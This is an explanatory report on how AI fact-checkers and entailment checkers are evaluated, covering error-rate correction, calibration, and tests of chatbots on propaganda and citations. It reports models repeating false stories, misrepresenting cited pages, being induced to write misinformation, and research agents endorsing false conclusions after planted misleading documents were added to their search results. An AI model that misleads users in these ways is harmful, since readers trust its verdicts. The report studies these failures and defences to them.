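Court filings call for strictness throughout, because a filing has few enough citations for a lawyer to examine every flag, and errors can bring penalties. Hobbs and Hinson cite a database of 2,292 cases involving fabricated or suspect AI content, and a California appeals court that fined a lawyer $5,000 for citing a case that doesn't exist. An entailment checker can't catch that error by itself, because it has no passage to compare with the claim, so somebody first has to look up the case. In September 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a US federal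 appeals court, proposed that a person verify all the authorities and quotations in any filing prepared with generative AI. Under such a rule, a checker could help a lawyer find problems but couldn't replace the lawyer's own reading.

A missed error in a medical summary can be dangerous, since one wrong dose makes an otherwise accurate summary misleading. A false flag can also be dangerous if software deletes every flagged sentence, because it could remove a correct allergy warning. A strict checker is therefore safer when a clinician reviews the flagged sentences than when software deletes them.

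These costs can be turned into a cut-off. If a false flag costs F and a missed unsupported claim costs M, a checker should flag a claim when the probability that it is unsupported exceeds

F / (F + M).

If missing an unsupported claim is 19 times as bad as flagging a supported one, the cut-off for flagging a claim is a 5% probability that it is unsupported. This rule works only if the checker's probabilities are accurate.

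### Correcting a measured rate

Researchers also use checkers to measure other models. They have a model write summaries, run a checker on the claims, and report the share flagged as the model's error rate. The observed flag rate r combines correct and false flags:

r = uc + (1 − u)(1 − k).

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

u = (r + k − 1) / (c + k − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula in terms of the share judged correct. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common something is from an imperfect test.

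Averaged over the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact, GauntletScore flags 77.2% of unsupported claims and accepts 81.9% of supported ones. At those rates, it would flag about 21% of claims from a model that makes 5% unsupported claims, and about 24% from a model that makes 10%. The second model's true rate is twice the first's, but its measured rate is only 14% higher. A model that made no unsupported claims would still have a measured rate of 18.1%, because GauntletScore wrongly flags that share of supported claims. Correcting the second model's measured rate for these errors gives (0.240 + 0.819 − 1) / (0.772 + 0.819 − 1) = 0.059 / 0.591, or 10%, which is its true rate.

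The raw error rate measured by a checker is too high when errors are rare and too low when they are common. For this checker, false alarms and missed errors cancel out when the true error rate is about 44%.

Adjusting for a model's errors can change an estimate substantially. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability in UK Police Incident Logs* (2026) used a model to look for signs of substance misuse in 2,977 logs. The model flagged 12.8% of them, but the estimate fell to 5.0% after an adjustment for the errors that reviewers had found in its classifications.

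*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes the opposite problem, a judge that recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns in AI agents that carry out transactions. If such a judge flags 10% of cases and raises no false flags, the true failure rate is about 50%. The paper's judge flagged no cases in one set, which is almost no evidence about the true failure rate there, because no formula can recover failures that a judge never detects.

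### When the correction fails

The formula needs the checker's own error rates, which have to come from claims that people have labelled. If people label s supported and n unsupported claims, and the checker then judges a very large number of others, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √[(1 − u)² k(1 − k)/s + u² c(1 − c)/n] / (c + k − 1).

This is the formula that Lee and colleagues use, without its small-sample adjustments. At a true rate of 5% and the average rates above, 200 labelled supported claims give a margin of error of nearly nine percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to two points takes about 3,700 such claims. Without a checker, people could get the same two-point margin by labelling about 460 randomly chosen claims. The checker saves labour only if it is more accurate than the average rates used here, or if researchers can reuse the labels to measure many models.

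Reusing a checker's error rates assumes that they stay the same from one set of claims to another. In Hobbs and Hinson's results, GauntletScore flagged 72.9% of claims on WiCE, the set of Wikipedia citations, close to the true rate of 69.0%. Correcting that figure with the system's average error rates gives 92.7%, which is much further from the true rate. The system is stricter on WiCE than on most other datasets, so its average error rates don't apply there.

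A judge's error rates can also differ between the models being compared. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark exam answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, the denominator of the formula, c + k − 1, was 0.09 for one judge on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Dividing by a number as small as 0.09 greatly magnifies any mistake in the estimated rates. In one comparison that used the same error rates for both models, the corrected result ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence.

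Fiedler found another method more dependable. It starts with the error rate that people found in a labelled sample of a model's output, then adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the checker's flag rate on the full output and its flag rate on the sample. However, each model needs its own labels, and Lee and colleagues argue that such methods can be biased if the labelled sample differs from the rest of the claims. Labelling a random sample of each model's claims would address both problems but require more human work.

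### Checkers that disagree about the same models

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) examined what happens when researchers rely on one checker to compare models. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three MiniCheck models on the development data of LLM-AggreFact, splitting RAGTruth into its four parts, for 14 datasets in total.

The two best checkers, GPT-4 Turbo (76.2%) and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck (77.4%), had similar average balanced accuracy, but they often flagged different claims. On 5 of the 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one checker were flagged by both. The choice of checker would therefore change which errors a developer found when studying a model.

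The checkers also misjudged how often models made unsupported claims. On TofuEval's interview summaries, all five had balanced accuracies of 68–72%, but three underestimated every model's error rate and the other two overestimated it. GPT-4 Turbo's estimates were up to 12.9 points too low for single claims and up to 29.8 points too low for whole summaries. The gap was larger for summaries because missing one unsupported claim can make a faulty summary look faithful.

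Checkers were somewhat more reliable at ranking models. GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs of models and the larger MiniCheck misjudged 20%, but only by finding a significant difference where the human labels showed none, or by missing one that the labels did show. When people found one model significantly better than another, no checker ranked them in the opposite order. This is encouraging, although no dataset included more than six models, and many of those were too similar to tell apart.

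Godbole and Jia traced some of the errors to two biases:

- **Against paraphrase:** they measured how many of a claim's two-word sequences also appear in the document. The checkers wrongly rejected more supported claims when the overlap was low. When it was high, they missed about half of the unsupported claims in summaries and long answers. A model that copies its source can therefore score better than one that restates it accurately.
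- **Against distant evidence:** they forced the larger MiniCheck to read documents in 500-token chunks. Where no single chunk contained all the wording that a claim shared with the document, more than 10% of verdicts changed to "unsupported" on 8 of 11 datasets. Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%.

They then compared ways of correcting the larger MiniCheck's estimates on RAGTruth. They set up each correction using one model's labelled claims and tested it on the other five models. The table shows the average error in the estimated rate, in percentage points.

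| Type of text | No correction | Formula | Adjusted cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The formula made three of the four estimates worse. It did especially badly when the labelled claims came from the most accurate model, which had made too few unsupported claims to estimate what share of them the checker catches.

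The adjusted cut-off, which worked better, is the score at which the checker flags as many claims as people do, so that false flags and misses cancel out. That balance should hold only while the base rate stays similar. A cut-off chosen for the highest balanced accuracy made all four estimates worse, with average errors of 10 to 20 points, so the best cut-off for judging individual claims can be a poor choice for measuring a rate.

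All five checkers date from 2024 or earlier. Godbole and Jia also treated the human labels as correct, which overstates the checkers' errors. But accuracy varies widely between datasets, as GauntletScore's results on news summaries and Wikipedia citations show.

### Vectara's leaderboard and FaithJudge

The company Vectara runs a well-known leaderboard that depends on a single checker, its own HHEM. Vectara says each model summarises over 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The reported hallucination rate leaves out articles that the model declined to summarise.

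According to Hobbs and Hinson, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2% on 22 October 2026. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Newer models may actually add more unsupported material to their summaries. They may also paraphrase more or combine distant parts of an article, and a checker with the biases that Godbole and Jia found would penalise both. Longer summaries would raise the rate as well, since one unsupported claim is enough for the whole summary to count as unsupported. The leaderboard's figures alone can't separate these explanations.

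The rates do limit how often HHEM could have wrongly flagged faithful summaries. When Vectara introduced the current version, HHEM flagged 3.3% of the best model's summaries. If it had wrongly flagged 10% of that model's faithful summaries, the rate would have been higher unless most of the summaries were unfaithful. This limit applies only to that model, and the 3.3% figure doesn't show how many unfaithful summaries HHEM missed.

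In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier, open version of HHEM, although several of them work at Vectara. Its balanced accuracy for whole summaries was 64.4% on RAGTruth and 69.4% on TofuEval's meetings. The commercial version on the current leaderboard may well be better.

FaithJudge is a different kind of checker. Before judging a summary, it reads other models' summaries of the same article, in which people have marked the unsupported parts. With o3-mini as the judge, it reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on the FaithBench summaries, leaving out the "benign" and "questionable" cases. The best of the ordinary methods reached 68.8%. FaithJudge also ranked ten models more as people did, putting 6 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 16 for the older HHEM leaderboard. The method works only for articles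 whose summaries people have already annotated, so it can't replace a general checker.

Even with those annotations, the measured rate depends heavily on which model acts as judge. Tamber and colleagues had three judges assess the same 511 responses from each of three models:

| Model assessed | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 (10%) | 31 (6%) | 71 (14%) |
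| o3-mini | 64 (13%) | 29 (6%) | 94 (18%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 (21%) | 72 (14%) | 110 (22%) |

All three judges ranked Llama last, but one judge's rate for Gemini's responses was more than double another's. Rates from leaderboards that use different checkers therefore can't be compared.

### Calibration

A checker is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 100 verdicts with 90% confidence, about 90 should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within groups of verdicts with similar confidence, averaged across the groups and weighted by group size.

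Duan and colleagues measured it on their JEVal benchmark. General models had to write out their probabilities.

| Model | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SII-Decision-27B | 1.5 |
| Kev-27B | 3.6 |
| Jev | 5.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, with thinking | 7.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with thinking | 10.1 |
| Nimble-9B | 10.5 |
| GPT-6-Luna, without thinking | 11.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, without thinking | 17.0 |

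The best decision models were better calibrated than every general model tested, and thinking improved calibration in all three models that ran with and without it. A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. The smallest Kev model answered half the questions wrongly, but its calibration error was only 4.3 points because its confidence was suitably low.

Jev did much worse when the answer depended on chance. Duan and colleagues gave it 100 problems, each with four possible outcomes whose probabilities were known. Jev picked the most likely outcome every time, but assigned that outcome an average probability of 89% when the true average was 36%. Models that reasoned before answering gave nearly exact probabilities. Most JEVal questions have one definite answer, so Jev can be fairly well calibrated on them and still be overconfident when the evidence leaves several possibilities open.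 This is a reason to distrust its probabilities for ambiguous claims in particular, although the test didn't include any claim checking.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a checker is well calibrated on RAGTruth, where 7.8% of claims are unsupported, and gives a claim a 10% chance of being unsupported. If the checker is then used on text where 40% of claims are unsupported, and supported and unsupported claims each look the same as before, the odds that a claim with that score is unsupported rise about eightfold. The true chance is then about 47%. A newsroom that set its cut-off on text with few unsupported claims would pass many such claims, so it needs to recheck the cut-off whenever the source of its claims changes.

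### Abstention

A checker can also decline to answer when it is unsure and leave the claim to a person. This doesn't require good calibration. The checker's probabilities can all be too high, as long as less confident answers are wrong at least as often as more confident ones. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) proves that, under this condition, raising the confidence cut-off never increases the error rate among the remaining answers. The condition can fail, as it seemed to when using Jev's confidence to choose which claims to pass to a larger model worked no better than choosing at random.

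Accuracy on the answered claims can make abstention look more useful than it is. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested a system that searches for evidence and can answer "uncertain". It declined 6 of 95 claims and made two mistakes on the other 89, for an accuracy of 97.8%. A simpler search system built on the same model, GPT-5.4, answered all 95 claims and also made two mistakes. The system that abstained therefore left people six claims to check and made no fewer mistakes. With so few claims and mistakes, the test can't show whether abstention would help on harder material.

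Abstention is worthwhile if the checker would have been wrong unusually often on the claims it declines to judge. A developer can test this by recording the verdict the checker would have given on each of those claims and comparing the verdicts with human labels.

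## Automated fact-checkers tested on real claims

In most of the tests so far, the checker received a passage along with the claim. An automated fact-checker starts with only a rumour, a speech or a chatbot's answer, so it has to find the passage too. Its work has five stages:

1. Pick out a claim that evidence could settle.
2. Search for sources.
3. Judge whether each source supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.
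4. Decide how far to trust each source.
5. Give a verdict.

Entailment is only one of these stages, and a mistake at any of the others can make the verdict wrong.

### A fake magazine report

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) shows how this happens with a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. NPR, the US public broadcaster, ran the test with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The story came from a video that imitated the French magazine *Le Point*, which never published such a report. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media spread the video. When the testers asked Meta AI about the story, it attributed the claim to *Le Point* and summarised the supposed report.

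| Stage | What a fact-checker should do | A possible mistake | Entailment error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out the claim | Check whether soldiers stayed illegally | Check only whether France treated Ukrainian soldiers | No |
| Find sources | Look for the original article and official figures | Find only sites that repeat the video | No |
| Judge entailment | Compare the claim with each source | Treat an article about medical treatment as support for the claim about illegal stays | Yes |
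| Weigh sources | Discover that *Le Point* never ran the story | Trust the magazine's name on the video | No |
| Give a verdict | Open by stating that no reliable source supports the story | Repeat the story and leave the doubts to the end | No |

Meta AI probably made no entailment error, because a page that repeats the video does support the claim, even if the claim is false. Its main mistake was relying on the name on the video. The answer made this worse by not mentioning until the sixth paragraph that Meta AI had found no official confirmation of the illegal stays.

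Exposing the forgery removes the support for the story but doesn't contradict it, since soldiers could have overstayed without *Le Point* reporting it. Fact-checkers have good reason to call an invented story false, but they infer this partly from how the story arose, information that an entailment checker is never given.

Counting sources doesn't solve the problem either. When NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots in 2025, six repeated the false claim that China had sent cargo planes with military aid to Iran. Perplexity's automated account on X also called the story true, citing "multiple credible reports". Reports that copy the same mistake are no better evidence than a single report, so a fact-checker has to trace where each one got its information.

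### Finding evidence and judging it

Most benchmarks either supply the evidence or score only the final verdict, so they can't show whether a fact-checker failed at finding the evidence or at judging it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) introduces JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese benchmark that separates the two stages.

The researchers took 85 questions about misleading stories from Japanese social media and collected two answers to each from a pool of 11 models. Another model split the answers into 1,913 claims. Three professional annotators compared each claim with up to ten web pages from approved sites, such as those of newspapers and government departments. The researchers left out two fact-checking sites because their articles might reveal the verdict. Of the claims that the annotators could settle, 21% were wrong.

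Six models then judged the 1,738 claims that had a usable label. The table shows macro F1 for the three verdicts when the models were given the date each label applied to.

| Model | No evidence | Decisive passage | Page containing it | Excerpts from up to ten pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55.7 | 77.6 | 71.6 | 70.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3 | 76.1 | 72.6 | 70.7 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 47.4 | 74.1 | 67.5 | 61.8 |
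| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 48.9 | 74.5 | 66.4 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 43.7 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 41.8 | 68.4 | 58.2 | 52.1 |

GPT-5.1 lost 7 points when it had to find the decisive passage among the excerpts, but even when given that passage, it was 22 points short of a perfect score. All six models had more trouble judging entailment than finding the passage on this test. Three of the four open models, which have only 8 to 12 billion parameters, lost more than the commercial ones when they had to find the passage. Llama-3.1-Swallow and Mistral-Nemo-Ja each lost 16 points.

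The test makes finding evidence look easier than it is, because Niwa and colleagues ran the searches in advance and made sure one excerpt contained the decisive passage. A real search may return nothing useful. The labels may also explain some of the 22 points. If one annotator marked a claim supported and the other two found too little evidence, the claim was labeled "supported". This rule makes sense if the first annotator found something the others missed, but it also lets one lenient annotator decide the label. The effect is probably modest, because two further annotators who saw the chosen passages agreed with the labels on 94% of a sample of 50 claims.

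The annotators also marked how each claim related to the question. For "Is it free to call an ambulance in Japan?", one answer claimed that calling an ambulance normally incurs a fee. That claim answers the question directly, and it is wrong. A claim that the hospital may charge for treatment is supplementary. Every model was less accurate on the direct answers:

| Model | Direct answers (%) | Supplementary claims (%) |
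|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7 | 74.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 71.0 | 74.6 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 64.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 69.7 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 56.3 | 68.7 |

These accuracies are from tests in which the model was given the page containing the evidence. The gap is statistically significant for Sonnet 5, Mistral-Nemo-Ja and Llama-3.1-Swallow. The mix of labels is nearly the same for both kinds of claim, so it doesn't explain the gap. The cause may be that the direct answers concern the disputed part of a misleading story, while supplementary claims are often routine background.

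Supplementary claims outnumber direct answers by about 2.5 to one, so the overall score mostly reflects supplementary claims, which matter less. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 74.6%, but GPT-5.1 was better on direct answers.

The advice to show a checker the full text that a claim came from may not suit every model. In another experiment, Niwa and colleagues added the original question and answer to the prompt and told the models to use them only to work out what the claim referred to. With the decisive passage, Sonnet 5's score barely changed and GPT-5.1's fell by 6 points. The open models' scores fell sharply. LLM-jp-4 went from calling 54% of claims supported to 93%, as if it were treating the answer under test as evidence. A developer who uses a small checker should probably rewrite each claim to stand alone instead of supplying the full text.

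### Deciding what to check

Fact-checkers have time to check only a small share of what people publish, so which claims they choose matters too. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined in *VEX-Bench* how AI-written misinformation could exploit that choice. They used seven methods to elicit false articles from seven models on 60 topics, such as health and finance. For each combination, they asked the model both to invent an article and to distort a true one, which gave 5,880 attempts.

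A language model rated each article from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

- how many specific, checkable claims it contains
- how much harm it could do if people believed it
- how credible its sources appear
- how closely it resembles real journalism
- how much work it would take to check

The overall score, with every term scaled from 0 to 1, is

VEX = (share of valid outputs) × (share of requests not refused) × (average of the five ratings).

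Suppose a model gives valid output 90% of the time, refuses 20% of requests, and writes articles with an average rating of 0.7. Its score is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50.

The methods that most reliably produced false articles didn't always produce the ones that looked hardest to check. Some articles attributed claims to real institutions, and a fact-checking agent with web search couldn't settle those claims without an expert or unpublished data. Checking an article with such an agent cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating the article.

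This is a problem for anyone who decides what to check by looking for specific claims, serious harm and named institutions, because a model can supply all three cheaply. But the ratings measure how an article looks at first glance, not how newsrooms would spend their time. The cost ratio may also overstate the burden, because one check can deal with many articles. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the pro-Russian Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 that spread 207 false claims. That is about 17,000 articles per claim, so a system that recognises repeated claims would save most of the work.

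### Citations that mislead

Chatbots with web search carry out all five stages themselves and attach citations to the result. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, tested how well those citations hold up. They put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from medicine to programming, to ten models from five companies. They then downloaded the cited pages and scored 761,495 citations on whether:

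- the sentence reflects what the page contains (30.6% failed)
- the type of source suits the subject, so that a personal blog fails for a medical question (27.1% failed)
- the purpose of the page fits the question, so that an advertisement fails for a factual one (5.1% failed)

The first test is close to entailment, and the other two concern the source. Based on the published breakdown, about 7% of citations failed both the first and second tests. A perfect entailment checker would therefore approve the 69% of citations that reflect their page. About three in ten of those would still cite an unsuitable source.

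The models differed in which mistake they made more often. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of citations. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. All ten models gave the same answer to a question about vitamin A in fish oil, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs.

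Reasoning seems to help models represent their sources accurately, but not choose more suitable ones. Perplexity's reasoning model misrepresented its sources in 18.0% of citations, compared with 34.1% for the ordinary version, but its share of unsuitable sources differed by less than two percentage points. Models from the same company also tended to cite similar kinds of source, which suggests that the search system affects the choice of sources more than the language model does. That conclusion is tentative because the study covered only five companies.

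The 30.6% figure deserves some caution. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, although it agreed well with people on 200 sampled citations for each test. If a sentence draws on several pages, each page may support only part of it, so checking the sentence against one page at a time could count a fair citation as a failure. The rate is well above the 4–19% of claims that three judges found unsupported in the audit of Gemini's answers about videos.

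Seo, Jeong and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because most of the pages they couldn't download were from forums. That is a good reason to think they undercounted unsuitable sources, but it gives little reason to think that the models misrepresented the missing pages more often.

### Misleading documents and research agents

A source can look suitable and still be false. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested what happens when such a source reaches a research agent, a system that searches repeatedly and then writes a long report. The experiment worked as follows:

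1. For each of 100 research tasks, choose a false conclusion and confirm by hand that it is false.
2. Have a model write documents that support it. Attribute them to institutions of high, medium or low authority, and write them as papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts.
3. Have five models with web search check every document, and keep only those that all five call misleading.
4. Add the documents to the agent's search results.
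5. Count how many final reports endorse the false conclusion. Merely mentioning it doesn't count.

The table averages the results over six combinations of agent and model.

| What the agent met | Reports endorsing the false conclusion (%) |
|---|---|
| No misleading document | 0 |
| One document | 54.7 |
| Three documents | 61.0 |
| Three documents from low-authority institutions | 46.2 |
| Three documents written as social media posts | 37.5 |
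| Documents added before the research began | 40.5 |
| Documents added just before the report was written | 85.5 |

Unless the table indicates otherwise, the documents looked like papers from prestigious institutions. One document was usually enough to get a false conclusion endorsed. Adding more documents or changing the document's place in the search results made little difference. Google's Gemini Deep Research was more resistant to a single document, endorsing 27% of the false conclusions, but it endorsed 54% when there were three.

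An entailment checker would not have caught these errors, because the documents really did support the false conclusions.

The six agents ran on models from among the five that had called every document misleading. These models could evidently recognise the falsehood when asked to check the document, but often didn't when it was one of many sources in a larger task. The five models' perfect record is weak evidence of how well models detect misleading documents in general, because Zhu and colleagues discarded any document that a model failed to catch.

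They also tried two defences on one of the agents, which had endorsed 60–76% of the false conclusions, depending on the model it used. Telling it to confirm important claims with independent sources lowered the range to 37–57%. Having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim lowered it to 20–58%. With both defences, the rate ranged from 15% for the best model to 62% for the worst. The second agent searched the same contaminated results, which may explain why it sometimes accepted the documents too.

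These rates are a strong reason to check sources as evidence comes in, well before the final report. They don't show how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers made a misleading document available for every task.

### Tests of public chatbots

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reported an early large test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave every tool an excerpt from each article, 1,600 queries in all. The tools had to name the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results. According to the German broadcaster DW, the tools failed in 60% of cases, and failure rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity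 to 94% for Grok. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles and signalled doubt in only 15 answers.

NPR's July 2026 test looks much better. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The testers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed it was true ("why did this happen?"). They asked six popular chatbots with web access all 30 questions. An answer counted as a success only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

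The chatbots succeeded about three-quarters of the time. All six corrected the question when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR counted a chatbot answer as a complete failure if it never challenged the story, and a search page if its only relevant links repeated the story. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries above those results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's did not.

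Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported less reassuring results two days earlier. Several models had given it misinformation about fake content and false claims, both before and after it published its own articles about them. A checker that compares two texts can't assess some of this material. For example, *Fake image of Ryanair plane after passenger was nearly sucked out* concerns an AI-generated picture of a damaged aircraft window that doesn't match real photographs of the damage.

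Full Fact's first benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, is more favourable. Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and assessed the answers to 22 of them by hand for accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented outdated rules as current, and several described rules for one part of the UK as if they applied across the UK. An outdated rule usually points to a failure to find or weigh sources properly. Overextending a rule may be an entailment error, since it drops a limit that the source probably contained.

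### Why the results differ

Three more tests help explain the range of results. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) describes a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union in which journalists in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* used AI judges that agreed with an expert consensus 86% of the time. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims.

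| Test | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Tow Center, March 2025 | Misidentifying the source of an excerpt | 60% |
| BBC and European Broadcasting Union, October 2025 | At least one significant problem, including poor sourcing | 45% |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error | About 30% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Repeating a false claim | Over 28% |
| NPR, July 2026 | Not fully debunking a false story | About 25% |

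The tests measure different things. The Tow Center tested whether chatbots could identify where a quotation came from, and a chatbot can fail at that while getting the facts right. In the broadcasters' study, 31% of answers had sourcing problems and 20% had factual inaccuracies. NPR judged the gist of each answer rather than checking every sentence, so an answer that debunked a story could pass even if it contained a wrong date.

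The wording of the questions matters too. NewsGuard's regular audits include prompts from an imagined malicious user who wants help spreading a falsehood, while NPR used only neutral and leading questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) found that six chatbots' accuracy on emerging news was fragile when prompts were imperfect and varied widely between regions.

Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that chatbots are less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A rumour is therefore harder for a chatbot to check on its first day than after somebody has investigated it.

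Newer models are probably better, but the table is weak evidence of steady progress because the tasks changed along with the models. Individual products can also get worse. Euronews (2025) reports that Perplexity repeated no false claims in NewsGuard's 2024 test and 46% of them in August 2025. NPR found that chatbots did "surprisingly well," but their failure rate was not far from the rate of over 28% that NewsGuard had published as a warning. With 180 chatbot answers, NPR's failure rate has a margin of error of at least six percentage points either way, so the difference between the two rates may be due to chance.

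### How people respond to wrong verdicts

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on whether people believe it. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, a 2023 experiment, found that AI fact-checks can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. The models have improved greatly since then, but people may not have become better at spotting the mistakes that remain.

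Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports a similar finding from the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit organisation. The institute found that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems, either overlooking signs of error or assuming that the system's judgement is better than their own. Warnings are therefore a weak safeguard, especially when they come as late as Meta AI's did.

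Both findings also apply to professional reviewers. A person who sees the verdict first may look for reasons to agree with it. Showing the claim and source before the verdict should reduce this risk, though neither study tested this.

### How much human review to require

One argument for using fact-checkers without supervision is that human checking costs too much to do at scale. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three people's judgements, and nobody will pay that for every sentence a chatbot writes. Another is that most people would otherwise skim a page of search results, and NPR found that chatbots left fewer false stories unchallenged than those results did. For a reader curious about a rumour, an imperfect answer with links is often better than no check at all.

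That argument is weaker when an organisation publishes the verdict or acts on it automatically. One convincing false document can mislead an agent on many related questions, and nobody would be able to notice. A second model that searches the same web may well repeat the mistake.

Using the system as a first filter still saves much of the work. Full Fact uses models in a supporting role, and *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* describes how they help its fact-checkers review more material, faster. Usually, a person reviews the claims that the checker flags. This misses claims supported by unreliable sources, because an entailment checker passes them. A better filter would also flag claims that depend on a single source, an unfamiliar source or copies of the same report.

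It should also send people every claim that directly answers the question, whatever the verdict. Models judged these claims less accurately, and errors in them do more damage. These claims made up only a quarter of JSFactCheckBench, so having people check them all at $7.50 each would cost about $3,600, compared with $14,300 for the whole set.

Some uses justify human review of every verdict. The Tenth Circuit's proposed rule would require it for court filings, where a mistake can harm a client who didn't make it. Human review is just as justified for a published accusation against a named person.

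Human review helps only if the reviewer does more than repeat the entailment check. A reviewer who just compared Meta AI's answer with the fake video would have found that the two matched. To catch the error, they would have had to look for the story in *Le Point*.
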